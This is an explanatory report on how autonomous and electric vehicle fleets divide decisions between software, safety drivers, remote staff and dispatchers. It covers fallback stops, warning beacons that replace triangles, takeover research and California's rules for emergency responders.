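# Human override, decision review and hours-of-service compliance in autonomous and electric vehicle fleets

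## Who decides what in an automated fleet

Two kinds of software now do work that people used to do in fleets such as freight trucks and taxis. Planning software runs in an office or data centre and selects the vehicle, driver and route for each job, as well as where electric vehicles charge. Driving software runs in the vehicle and steers it. A company can use either without the other, and many trucking companies use only planning software.

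People can still step in on both. How fast they can do so and what happens to the vehicle depend on where they sit and what controls they have. Legal limits on a commercial driver's working hours clearly apply to someone who may have to take the wheel, but it is much less clear whether they apply to someone who only rides along.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to who or what performs the driving task. That task consists of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road in real time. It does not include choosing the destination or route, so a person or other software must still make those choices for a truck with no driver.

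At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and must constantly watch the road. At Level 3, the software performs the whole driving task in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, no one has to take over, so the vehicle must handle any failure without human help. Level 5 is Level 4 without restrictions on roads or weather, and it remains an aim. Engineers call the hardware and software at Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS), a term that excludes Level 2 systems however well they drive.

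Below Level 5, every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer built it. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, has expanded its ODD in stages. According to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), the company started between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, then added night driving, the road from Fort Worth to El Paso, and, in February 2026, a lane of about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix. Aurora says that fog, rain and heavy wind kept its trucks off the road roughly 40% of the time in 2025, and that its February 2026 software lets them drive in such conditions.

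When an automated driving system cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. The movement that gets it there, such as pulling onto the shoulder, is the minimal risk manoeuvre. John Sova of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, a roadside inspection association, told Overdrive that a Level 4 or 5 vehicle must be able to reach this condition without human intervention.

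An automation level describes what the developer designed the system to do, so a truck with Level 4 software may still have a person in the cab. PlusAI, another truck developer, said in December 2026 that its Level 4 software was being used to haul paid freight in Texas with a safety driver aboard.

### One load, from booking to delivery

According to Aurora, which supplies the driving system, the American carrier Value Truck plans to run automated trucks on the highway between Laredo, on the Mexican border, and Dallas, and to keep its own drivers for local freight. The example below follows a trailer of retail goods on that route. Its details are invented, and companies differ, but the division of work is typical of this arrangement.

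The shipper offers the load. The carrier's planning software compares the price and delivery time with the trucks it has free, and accepts. It would pass the decision on an unusual load to a dispatcher, the person who assigns loads, vehicles and drivers. The software then splits the trip into a short local leg, a long highway leg and another local leg. It checks that both local drivers have enough legal hours left and that the weather forecast for the highway is within the automated truck's ODD. If storms are coming, the dispatcher can hold the load or give it to a truck with a human driver.

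In Laredo, a driver couples the trailer, inspects it and takes it to a terminal beside the highway. The driver makes every driving decision for those few miles. The dispatcher can phone with a new instruction but cannot apply the brakes. At the terminal, staff move the trailer to the automated tractor, check it and release it.

On the highway, the ADS selects the lane, the speed and the gap to the car ahead. Staff monitor the trip remotely. TribLive reports that Aurora does this and in some cases puts an observer in the cab. Two hours north, police have closed the road and an officer is waving traffic through a gap in the median. The software cannot interpret the scene with enough confidence, so the truck slows down and requests help. A remote assistant looks at the camera images and confirms that the truck may use the gap, but the ADS still steers.

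Later a sensor detects a tyre losing pressure fast. The ADS pulls the truck onto the shoulder and stops it without waiting for human approval, and the remote staff receive an alert.

The load is now late, and the dispatcher has twenty minutes to settle a new plan. The planning software proposes a rescue tractor, a new delivery slot and the same local driver for the last leg. She accepts the tractor and the slot but changes the driver, because she knows how long trucks queue at that warehouse and the proposed driver would run out of hours while waiting. Her decision affects the delivery as much as the tyre alarm did.

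Some automated routes may no longer need separate local legs. Overdrive describes automated runs straight to customers' sites, including one between Dallas and Laredo that the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines operates for the berry company Driscoll's. Aurora has not yet validated those routes for driverless operation, so the trucks carry a person who can take over.

### What each person can make the vehicle do

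| Person | Place | Power over the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat | Full control: must watch the ADS and can brake, steer or switch it off |
| Observer | Anywhere in the cab | None: has no part in the driving |
| Remote assistant | Distant centre | Gives advice or answers, such as approval of a path; the ADS keeps driving |
| Remote driver | Distant centre | Steers, brakes and accelerates in real time over a data link |
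| Dispatcher | Office | Changes the job: load, route, departure, destination, human driver |

Job titles are a poor guide to who decides what in an automated fleet. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that trucks from Kodiak, a rival of Aurora, were completing the run between the two cities without a "safety observer" taking control. Someone who can take control is a safety driver, even if their title is "observer".

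It is harder to say whether Aurora's observers count as drivers. ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026) reports that the observer sat in the back seat on the company's first driverless trips in 2025. Weeks later, the truck maker Paccar pushed for the observer to sit behind the wheel because the trucks still contained prototype parts. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) calls this person a "partner-requested observer", and the company says that its system is responsible for all driving tasks on the driverless routes. Yet the observers hold commercial driving licences and sit in front of working pedals, so they could brake. They are observers because of their job description, not the hardware. Sova makes the same legal distinction between an observer, who has "no interaction with the vehicle", and someone who is there to intervene, who counts as a driver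 under the hours rules.

Terms for remote staff are just as loose. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) writes that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, will need more "teleoperators". UA.News' retelling of the article, *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026), describes them as operators who remotely control the vehicles in problematic situations. Either phrase could mean a person who steers the car from a desk or a person who clicks on one of two suggested paths, and those two jobs have very different safety problems.

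### Three things called "override"

An override is any action by a person or a protective system that replaces or blocks what the fleet's software would otherwise do. Examples include the tyre alarm, the remote assistant's answer and the dispatcher's change of driver. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates, and no standard sets them.

The decision to stop a moving vehicle has to be made within seconds. A truck travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres every second, so if a person takes three seconds to notice a hazard and react, the truck travels about 87 metres before the brakes engage. A remote operator takes longer, because the video link adds a delay and the operator may have to turn from another screen and make sense of the scene. In practice, an emergency stop has to come from the vehicle itself or from a person who is already watching with a control at hand.

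A person **answering a vehicle's question** has seconds to minutes, because the vehicle has slowed or stopped, or can safely do so while it waits. The tolerable wait depends mostly on the vehicle's location. Standing still for a minute is dangerous in a live highway lane but does almost no harm at a depot gate.

A dispatcher has minutes to hours to change a plan before the fleet carries it out. In that time, the dispatcher can look up a driver's remaining hours, call the customer and compare two routes. The only hard deadline is when the truck leaves or passes the last useful exit.

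A single alert system with one queue and one button is a poor fit for an automated fleet, because different alerts need different defaults when nobody responds. An emergency stop must go ahead without a reply. If a question goes unanswered, the vehicle should wait, or enter a minimal risk condition if waiting is unsafe. If nobody reviews a plan, the sensible default may be to hold the load or to let the old plan run, depending on the freight.

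False alarms also differ in the harm they do. A needless hard stop on a highway endangers the traffic behind, so whatever triggers it has to be fast and very rarely wrong. A needless question wastes a minute of an assistant's time. A needless plan review wastes only a little of a dispatcher's attention, but a dispatcher who gets two hundred a day may approve them unread. The confidence level below which software should hand over to a person therefore has to differ from case to case.

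Urgent decisions and decisions that need checking require different channels. A tyre alarm sent to a dispatcher's inbox arrives too late, while a change of destination that takes effect as quickly as braking leaves no time to check whether a driver is free at the other end.

Two cases are borderline. A dispatcher who cancels a trip while the truck is moving has changed a plan, even if the truck stops as a result, as long as the ADS chooses where and when it can safely leave the road. A remote driver has the same time limits as someone in the cab, which is a large part of why remote driving is difficult.

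### How far deployment has come

Automated taxis are far ahead of automated trucks. Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet size, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The best recent figure is roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, with plans for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf takes these numbers from the news site Semafor, which relied on unnamed sources.

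Public records give a partial check. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026. The data also show that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives there carry no passenger, and where an empty car goes next is a planning decision. In Texas, *Robotaxi au Texas* (Tesla Mag, 2026) counted 1,297 Waymo vehicles and 1,302 Tesla vehicles on the state register on 11 November. *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) put Tesla's total at more than 1,500 later that month, up from 42 in May. As Tesla Mag notes, a registered vehicle may not be in service, and the register does not show whether a safety person rides along.

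Driverless trucks number in the dozens. Kodiak had delivered 37 by the end of September 2026, its chief executive said on an earnings call (NewsBreak, *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). That was only slightly more than the 35 reported for the end of June (Kodiak AI, 2026), but far more than the 10 reported on the previous November's call (MarketBeat, 2025). The trucks mainly haul sand for the company Atlas in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. At the time of the September-quarter call, Kodiak had not yet started long-haul highway service with nobody aboard. It planned to have five trucks carrying goods for IKEA on 219 miles of the Dallas–Houston road by the end of the year.

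Aurora had 30 trucks in February 2026, according to ABC15. At the end of October it had built more than 20 new driverless trucks that were about to join the fleet, and it expected to have 200 in operation by the end of December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. None of these figures is a count of trucks running with an empty cab. The 200-truck target looks ambitious because Aurora expected to reach 20 trucks a week only in early December. That rate yields about 80 by New Year, so much of the remainder would have to come from November. Among truck makers, Paccar does not yet plan to remove drivers, while Volvo's autonomous unit aims to start driverless operations in early 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

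Waymo's and Tesla's taxis are electric. Waymo runs Jaguars and Zeekr vans, with Hyundai Ioniq 5s to follow. The International LT and Western Star tractors that Aurora and Kodiak have adopted are diesel in their standard form. Among driverless fleets, battery limits therefore mostly affect taxis for now. Electric freight trucks generally have a human driver, whose hours the planner must fit around charging.

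### Who regulates what in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and their equipment, including the ADS, through defect investigations, recalls and crash reporting. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates motor carriers, the companies legally responsible for operating commercial trucks and buses. States regulate road use through licensing, traffic law and enforcement. The U.S. Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy keeps this division, according to *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

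The truck stopped on a Texas shoulder with a bad tyre falls under all of them. FMCSA's rules require a driver to set out warning triangles around a stopped truck, but in a driverless truck no one is in the cab to do this. In October 2026 the agency allowed carriers with Level 4 trucks to use cab-mounted beacons instead, despite heavy opposition from the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and truck safety groups. NHTSA decides which lamps manufacturers may fit, and Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* describes the agency's proposal for an optional cyan light to signal that an ADS is operating the vehicle. A police officer who stops behind the truck works under state law, and Texas now requires companies that run automated vehicles to register and to prepare emergency plans with local law enforcement.

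## How a vehicle stops itself when it cannot go on

The truck with the bad tyre reached the shoulder with fairly ordinary driving because everything else, including its brakes, steering, power supply and sensors, still worked. Engineers design the fallback, the whole sequence from fault to standstill, for harder cases, in which the broken part may be one that the truck needs in order to stop.

### From fault to standstill

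Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that SAE's definitions give two triggers for a fallback. One is a failure that affects how well the vehicle drives, and the other is the vehicle leaving its operational design domain (ODD).

The vehicle has to detect by itself both faults and when it is leaving its ODD. Its computers exchange status messages many times a second, and a missing message counts as a fault. They also compare sensors with one another, so a radar that shows an empty lane while the cameras show a stopped car is suspect. They compare commands with results too. If the computer commands a certain braking force and the truck slows less than it should, something in the brakes has failed. Detecting an exit from the ODD takes other checks, such as measuring rain and visibility. A fog bank may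 be harder to anticipate than the end of the mapped road.

Not every fault requires a stop. Brettin and colleagues use the term "fail-degraded" for a system that still does its job safely, though less well than normal. A truck that has lost one of several overlapping cameras might drive on slowly to the next terminal. If it cannot continue safely, the software has to choose the best stop possible with the equipment that still works.

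The computer that makes this choice may itself fail. As a common precaution, the main computer keeps sending a stopping path to a second computer, which follows the latest one if the messages stop. The path quickly becomes outdated because it cannot account for a car that cuts in after it was calculated, so the second computer needs some sensors of its own. Brettin and colleagues go further and argue that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it ends well.

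To stop itself safely, a truck must still be able to brake and steer after a part fails. In an ordinary truck the driver is part of the backup, because a person can still turn the wheel by force if the power steering fails. A Level 4 truck may have nobody in the cab, so it needs a second way to control the brakes and a second steering motor (or one motor with two independent sets of windings). The main and backup systems need separate power supplies, because otherwise one broken cable could disable both. The backup also needs regular tests, or it could fail unnoticed and be unavailable when the main system fails.

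Heavy trucks with air brakes also have springs that clamp the brakes on when air pressure falls too low, a protection that long predates automation. The springs need no software or electricity, but they give little control over how hard the truck brakes and none over where it goes.

Once the vehicle is slowing, it has to warn the traffic around it, usually with its hazard lights, and send its position and the fault to remote staff, who may then be able to help it continue or arrange a recovery. Current federal lighting rules are written for vehicles with a driver who can press the hazard-light switch. Land Line reports that the NHTSA proposal for a cyan light would also update the requirements for manual hazard-light controls in vehicles that only an ADS can drive.

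### Straight, in-lane and shoulder stops

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out a framework for minimal risk manoeuvres in ISO 23793-1 (2024). The manoeuvres differ mainly in how much control the vehicle still has and where it comes to rest.

| Manoeuvre | What must still work | Where the vehicle ends up | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | Wherever its heading takes it | Leaving the lane on a bend |
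| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and enough sensing to follow the lane | In a live traffic lane | A collision from behind |
| Shoulder stop | All of the above, plus a view to the side and rear and a usable shoulder | Beside the traffic | Changing lanes with damaged equipment |

A straight stop at highway speed is a last resort for a truck that can no longer steer, because even on a gentle bend the truck soon leaves its lane. A truck 2.6 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has about half a metre to spare on each side. If it brakes with its wheels pointing straight ahead on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, it crosses the lane line after about 33 metres, or just over a second at 65 miles per hour. After 141 metres it is 10 metres off course.

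Even on a straight road, a vehicle that brakes to a stop may be hit from behind. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven vehicle that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle following. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions. The simulation did not cover highways or heavy trucks, so it does not estimate crash risk on a freight route.

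Standards use these terms differently. ISO's framework counts an in-lane stop as a minimal risk manoeuvre. Brettin and colleagues note that SAE lists it as an example of "failure mitigation", which SAE distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition. A developer's claim that its truck "always reaches a minimal risk condition" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the truck would stop. "Minimal risk" means the least risk available at the time, which may still be high after a severe failure.

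### What a stop from 65 miles per hour demands

For steady braking, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, and the stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration. At 65 miles per hour (about 29 metres per second), a truck that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 141 metres and 10 seconds to stop. If it brakes more gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 281 metres and 19 seconds.

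The backup equipment must keep working for at least as long as the stop takes. Backup steering that works for 12 seconds is enough for the firmer stop but fails about two-thirds of the way through the gentler one. A shoulder stop can take much longer. If the nearest usable stopping place is a kilometre ahead and the truck slows to 45 miles per hour to get there, the manoeuvre lasts about 55 seconds with gentle braking. The truck needs steering, brakes, power and a view of the road throughout.

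The sensors that still work must also detect obstacles far enough ahead for the truck to stop. If a fault means the truck can recognise a stationary obstacle from only 150 metres away, the gentle stop is too long. The firmer stop leaves nine metres to spare, but only if braking begins at once. With a one-second delay, the truck must brake at about 3.5 metres per second squared. A loaded truck in good condition can do that on a dry road, but probably not on ice.

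Braking harder reduces the time the backup systems must last and the distance the sensors must cover, but it gives drivers behind less time to react. A truck with good sensors and working backups can slow gently and look for a shoulder, but one that has lost most of its forward view may have to brake hard in its lane, where a collision from behind is most likely. A developer can reduce the need for hard braking by fitting better backup sensors, or by limiting the truck's speed in conditions where a fault would leave it nearly blind.

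### When the stop itself does harm

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have focused on avoiding collisions and paid too little attention to how a stationary vehicle affects everyone else. They collected 11 publicly reported incidents from 2022 to 2026, using news reports, San Francisco city documents and an April 2024 California legislative hearing, which supplied five of the 11.

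The worst case of a robotaxi stopping by default was in Austin, Texas, where one stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. First responders had to move the car themselves, using powers and procedures described in the next section. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. The city's transport agency also complained of repeated unplanned stops that held up buses, light rail and streetcars.

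In another Austin case, several robotaxis correctly pulled over in severe weather, but some stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Better maps of where a stopped car would be in the way might have prevented this without changing when the cars stop.

Tandon and colleagues sort the incidents by the part of the driving software that they think fell short: perception (recognising what is there), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out). They assign seven incidents wholly or partly to control, six to planning and five to perception, with seven incidents in two categories. These labels are informed guesses. A news report can establish that a car blocked an ambulance, but the vehicle's logs would be needed to tell whether the software failed to recognise the ambulance or recognised it and chose a bad place to wait.

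The collection also matches the paper's title only loosely. One incident involves a food-delivery robot, and none involves a freight truck. In some incidents, the vehicle kept moving when it should have stopped. Cars drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires, and one drove away from police during a traffic stop. The paper gives no search method, and its authors call the collection a small sample that is not comprehensive. They also say they aimed for a representative sample, but the paper gives readers no way to check this.

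Such a list cannot provide an incident rate. Calculating one would require the number of miles driven or fallback stops made, and a count of the harmless stops, which rarely make the news. The eleven incidents could be nearly all the serious ones or a tiny fraction of them. The list also does not show whether robotaxis block ambulances more often than human drivers do.

Tandon and colleagues cite a pedestrian who ended up under a robotaxi after a human driver had struck her. They describe her in the text as pinned after the car stopped suddenly, but in a table as dragged. Cruise, the company that ran the car, recalled its software in November 2023 because it could make a car try to pull over after a crash when it should have stayed still. Pulling over caused the extra harm in this case, so the incident is poor evidence against stopping in place.

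The argument for stopping by default is that a stationary vehicle does not have to predict other drivers or interpret a police officer's gestures. Its own speed no longer adds to the force of a crash, and people have time to help. Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping effectively reduces the immediate risk of a collision.

They object that this calculation covers the vehicle's own risk and assumes that the surroundings can adapt, which an ambulance crew in a narrow street cannot do. A stop also creates work for other people, often police officers and firefighters already dealing with an emergency. And because vehicles in one fleet run the same software, one cause can stop many of them at once, as the later discussion of unanswered requests for help shows.

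The objection is right about where vehicles stop and how long they stay there, but it is a much weaker argument for driving on. A car that cannot interpret an emergency scene may do worse by continuing through it, as the fallen wires show. Developers can accept stopping as the last resort and still judge each stop by whether the vehicle left a lane free and how soon it could move again. A truck stopped on a highway has fewer ambulances to block than a vehicle stopped in a city centre, but the traffic behind it arrives much faster.

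### Warning traffic without a driver

A stopped truck remains a hazard until someone moves it. Federal rules give the driver ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the basic layout, which puts one device about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side and one about 100 feet away in each direction. On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, the farthest at 200 feet. Near a bend or the crest of a hill, the driver can place a triangle up to 500 feet back so that approaching traffic sees it before the truck.

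A car at 65 miles per hour covers 200 feet in about two seconds and 500 feet in about five. A bright lamp on the truck may be visible from farther away than any warning triangle on a straight, clear road, but drivers coming around a blind bend may not see it until it is too late.

Aurora and Waymo, which then had a trucking programme, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. FMCSA (2023) published their request for a five-year exemption on 3 March 2023 and later clarified that it covered a whole class of carriers with automated trucks. FMCSA (2024) refused the request in December 2024, writing that the application did not show how the companies would ensure at least the same level of safety. FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks* gives a more concrete reason. The beacons were only on the cab, at the front of the truck, and the agency found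 the evidence that drivers could see them from behind "inconclusive".

Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after FMCSA granted a temporary waiver. The waiver let Aurora use beacons for three months from 10 October (FMCSA, 2025). FMCSA renewed it three times, and *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026) extended it to 9 October 2026. FMCSA's April letter to Aurora (2026) lists the three rules the waiver lifted: where to place warning devices, how many and what kind to carry, and the requirement that such lamps burn steadily rather than flash.

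In April 2026, Aurora applied again for a five-year exemption, this time with operating data. According to Land Line's *Driverless trucks seek exemption to avoid regulatory roadblock* (2026), 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles in the first three months of the waiver. Their beacons had been on for nearly ten hours in total, and Aurora reported no faults. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los triángulos de advertencia* (2026) reports that FMCSA confirmed none of the trucks had crashed with its beacons on.

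Only the ten hours of beacon use, not the high mileage, can show how well the beacons work. There were no crashes in those ten hours, but if crashes happen at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as one every three hours and twenty minutes of beacon use, at 95% confidence. The record shows that the lamps switched on and stayed on, but it provides almost no evidence of whether they prevent collisions as well as warning triangles do.

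The studies of driver behaviour that FMCSA reviewed are better evidence. Infobae reports that drivers began to brake or change lanes farther from the stopped truck when they saw beacons than when they saw triangles. At night, they also passed the truck more slowly when they saw beacons. Measuring these behaviours makes sense when crashes are rare, but a result from a clear stretch of road would not show what happens around a bend.

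The exemption FMCSA then granted runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Garner-Bunch (2026) sets out the main conditions in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons*. The amber beacons must be visible from the front and rear and must come on as soon as possible, within five minutes. The ordinary hazard lights must stay on too. Carriers must report within five days any crash that occurs when the beacons are on or should be, and they must file annual reports. Infobae adds that the beacons need a redundant power source. Other carriers with Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency first and meet the conditions, and Kodiak has said it will.

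Several of these conditions fairly directly address the reasons for the earlier refusal. Rear visibility is now an explicit requirement, and the reports supply some of the monitoring that FMCSA had found lacking. The redundant power source addresses the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association's 2023 objection that a truck with an electrical failure might also lose its beacons. Nobody has to walk along the shoulder to set up beacons, which is an advantage with or without automation, and FMCSA has suggested that it could consider them for trucks with human drivers in a future rule.

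The association still opposes the exemption. It argues that beacons cannot replace triangles across the full range of bends, hills, weather and equipment failures, and asks what happens when a truck lies on its side. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, and that drivers may place them badly or be too injured to place them. The agency said it had "no data suggesting" that beacons fail more often in such cases, but a lack of data does not show that they fail less often either. The reply also does not address blind bends, where a working beacon can still be out of sight. A truck that can choose where to stop could avoid some of that danger by not stopping just past a bend, but a truck already making a straight stop does not have that choice.

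Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by cargo van in Texas and Oklahoma, petitioned the Seventh Circuit in September 2026 over the temporary waivers, arguing that they exposed him to extra danger from stopped trucks. FMCSA called the risk to him speculative. On 5 October the court refused to suspend the waiver while it considers the case. Giannoulias asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal material that he says came from a current Aurora employee. Aurora asked the court to seal the material.

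## How people at the vehicle take over or stop it

Many automated vehicles have someone in or beside them who may need to intervene. A safety driver sits at working controls and is trained to use them. A passenger usually has a screen and a button. A police officer at the window may never have dealt with that model and probably has an emergency to attend to.

### Taking back the wheel

A safety driver and the user of a Level 3 car can both take over by braking or steering. The safety driver often has to act without any warning from the software, while the Level 3 user, who may be reading, gets a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on the display.

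UN Regulation 157, which European countries and Japan among others apply to automated lane keeping on motorways, sets the timing of takeover requests. The car must make its request more insistent within four seconds. If the user still does not respond, the car stops itself, but it may not begin stopping until at least ten seconds after the request started. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, and the ADS must keep driving safely throughout. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the permitted road, the ADS must issue the request early enough to stop in time if the user does not respond. After a severe failure, it may begin the stop immediately.

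The regulation also requires the car to check that the user is able to respond. The car must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If the user leaves the seat, the car issues a takeover request. Turning the steering wheel overrides the software only above a certain force, so that an accidental bump does not switch off the automation.

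The United States has no federal equivalent. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for commercial use, describes a "fallback-ready user" in the driver's seat who is "receptive to a request to intervene". The developer must explain how a Level 3 vehicle reaches a controlled stop if that person fails to take over. The rules do not specify how many seconds the person has to take over.

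### How fast and how well people respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer when they held a phone or tablet, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover. A car also has to give its slowest users enough time, so the average is a poor guide to how much time it should allow, even though ten seconds looks generous by comparison.

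*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when asked, at 70 miles per hour with no emergency ahead. The median was about 4.5 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took 25.7 seconds, in which the car would travel about 800 metres. The long times partly reflect caution, because drivers had little reason to hurry without a hazard in view. They still matter for Level 3 automation, where a good takeover request comes before the danger is visible.

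Drivers who take over faster may also do it less well. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave 32 people in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided faster but handled the situation worse. A hand on the wheel after two seconds therefore shows that the person has reacted, but it is little evidence that they have checked the mirror or understood why the car alerted them.

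It is hard for a safety driver to stay ready for hours while almost nothing happens. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive. As the drive went on, the participants missed more hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they saw.

People supervising an automated vehicle can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, many apparently because they had come to expect the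 car to avoid it. This is a concern for anyone relying on a safety driver, because a camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have flagged those 21 people.

Most of these experiments used ordinary motorists, often in simulators. Professional test drivers have more training, but they also spend whole shifts with systems that seldom fail. In the best-known failure on a public road, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver was looking at a phone.

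California DMV's testing rules of April 2026 require a test driver who can take "immediate physical control" and is trained to recover from hazardous situations. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists what the driver must monitor: the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and the ADS's decisions. This is more than an ordinary driver monitors, and it does not get easier after several hours.

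The same document explains why the state dropped its old count of "disengagements", which included every precautionary or routine switch to manual driving. Companies now report a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation stopped the ADS from driving reliably. The old count made results look worse when test drivers were cautious. But the new reports may omit some of the more interesting cases, in which a driver steps in because a system that is working normally has made a poor choice.

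### What a passenger's stop button does

A passenger who presses a stop or pull-over button is asking the ADS to end the trip. Waymo's riders, for example, can choose "Pull over" on the cabin screen or in the app. The car looks for a suitable space, signals, moves over and stops. It may drive on for a while before stopping if it is on a bridge or beside a row of parked cars.

The emergency button on a factory machine usually cuts the power, because a stopped machine is generally safe. A moving car still needs electricity for its steering, sensors and lights, and in most designs for its normal braking as well. If the button cut only the drive motor, a car at 35 miles per hour could coast for several hundred metres. If it slammed on the brakes, it would create the dangers of a stop in a live lane. A button that requests a manoeuvre instead is also fairly harmless if a child or a drunk passenger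 presses it.

The drawback is that the car looks for a parking space before it stops, and a passenger who smells smoke would want to stop sooner. A separate "stop now" control could make the car brake firmly in its lane, with the ADS still steering and the hazard lights on. Neither control helps much if the computer that receives the request has failed. Also sending the request to the backup computer would help in some of those cases.

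Stopping is sometimes the wrong response, for instance when a passenger has collapsed and needs a hospital. The cabin buttons can't call an ambulance or change the car's destination, but remote staff can arrange either. The California DMV requires driverless passenger services to let passengers and remote staff talk to each other if a failure or another condition endangers people.

### What police and firefighters can order in California

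Robotaxis have blocked ambulances, which gave lawmakers a reason to specify what emergency crews may demand. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, took effect on 1 July 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already included the section's main duties in the regulations it adopted on 28 April.

California DMV requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds to run a free emergency telephone line whenever a vehicle is on a public road. Calls must be ones that "are picked up within 30 seconds" by remote staff with "situational awareness of the autonomous vehicle". The vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets an officer beside it reach those staff within 30 seconds. Staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs.

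The 30-second limit covers only the wait to reach a person. The rules set no time limit for the officer to explain the situation or for the staff to find the right car and deal with it. A crew with a patient on board will care more about how long these later steps take.

California's regulations require access to a manual override only "if the autonomous vehicle is equipped with an override system", so a company that builds a car without one does not have to add it. An override system must let police and firefighters "immobilize or cause the vehicle to move as necessary to respond to an emergency", and the manufacturer must train them to use it. The California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" without the condition.

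If a car has an ordinary steering wheel, an officer can get in and drive it out of the way once the automation is off. Climbing in is dangerous while the ADS might still pull away, so each manufacturer must publish a First Responder Interaction Plan that explains how to approach the vehicle, switch off autonomous mode and confirm that it is off. The plan also covers towing and disconnecting the electrical power, and the manufacturer must review it at least once a year.

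### Emergency geofencing

During a fire, officers may need to clear several streets at once, and they cannot walk up to every car. California lets emergency officials, including dispatchers, send the manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message" that marks an area by address, junction or coordinates and gives an initial duration. The manufacturer then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the identified area".

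The two-minute deadline applies to the instruction, and the rules set no deadline for emptying the area once the instruction has gone out. A car at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that was more than a kilometre from the fire when the message went out could legally reach it before receiving the instruction.

A marked-up draft of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* shows deleted wording that said operation in an avoidance area "is prohibited" until the public agency allowed travel again. Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the DMV agreed and changed the definition. The press release still uses the stronger terms, saying that a vehicle already inside "must exit" and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

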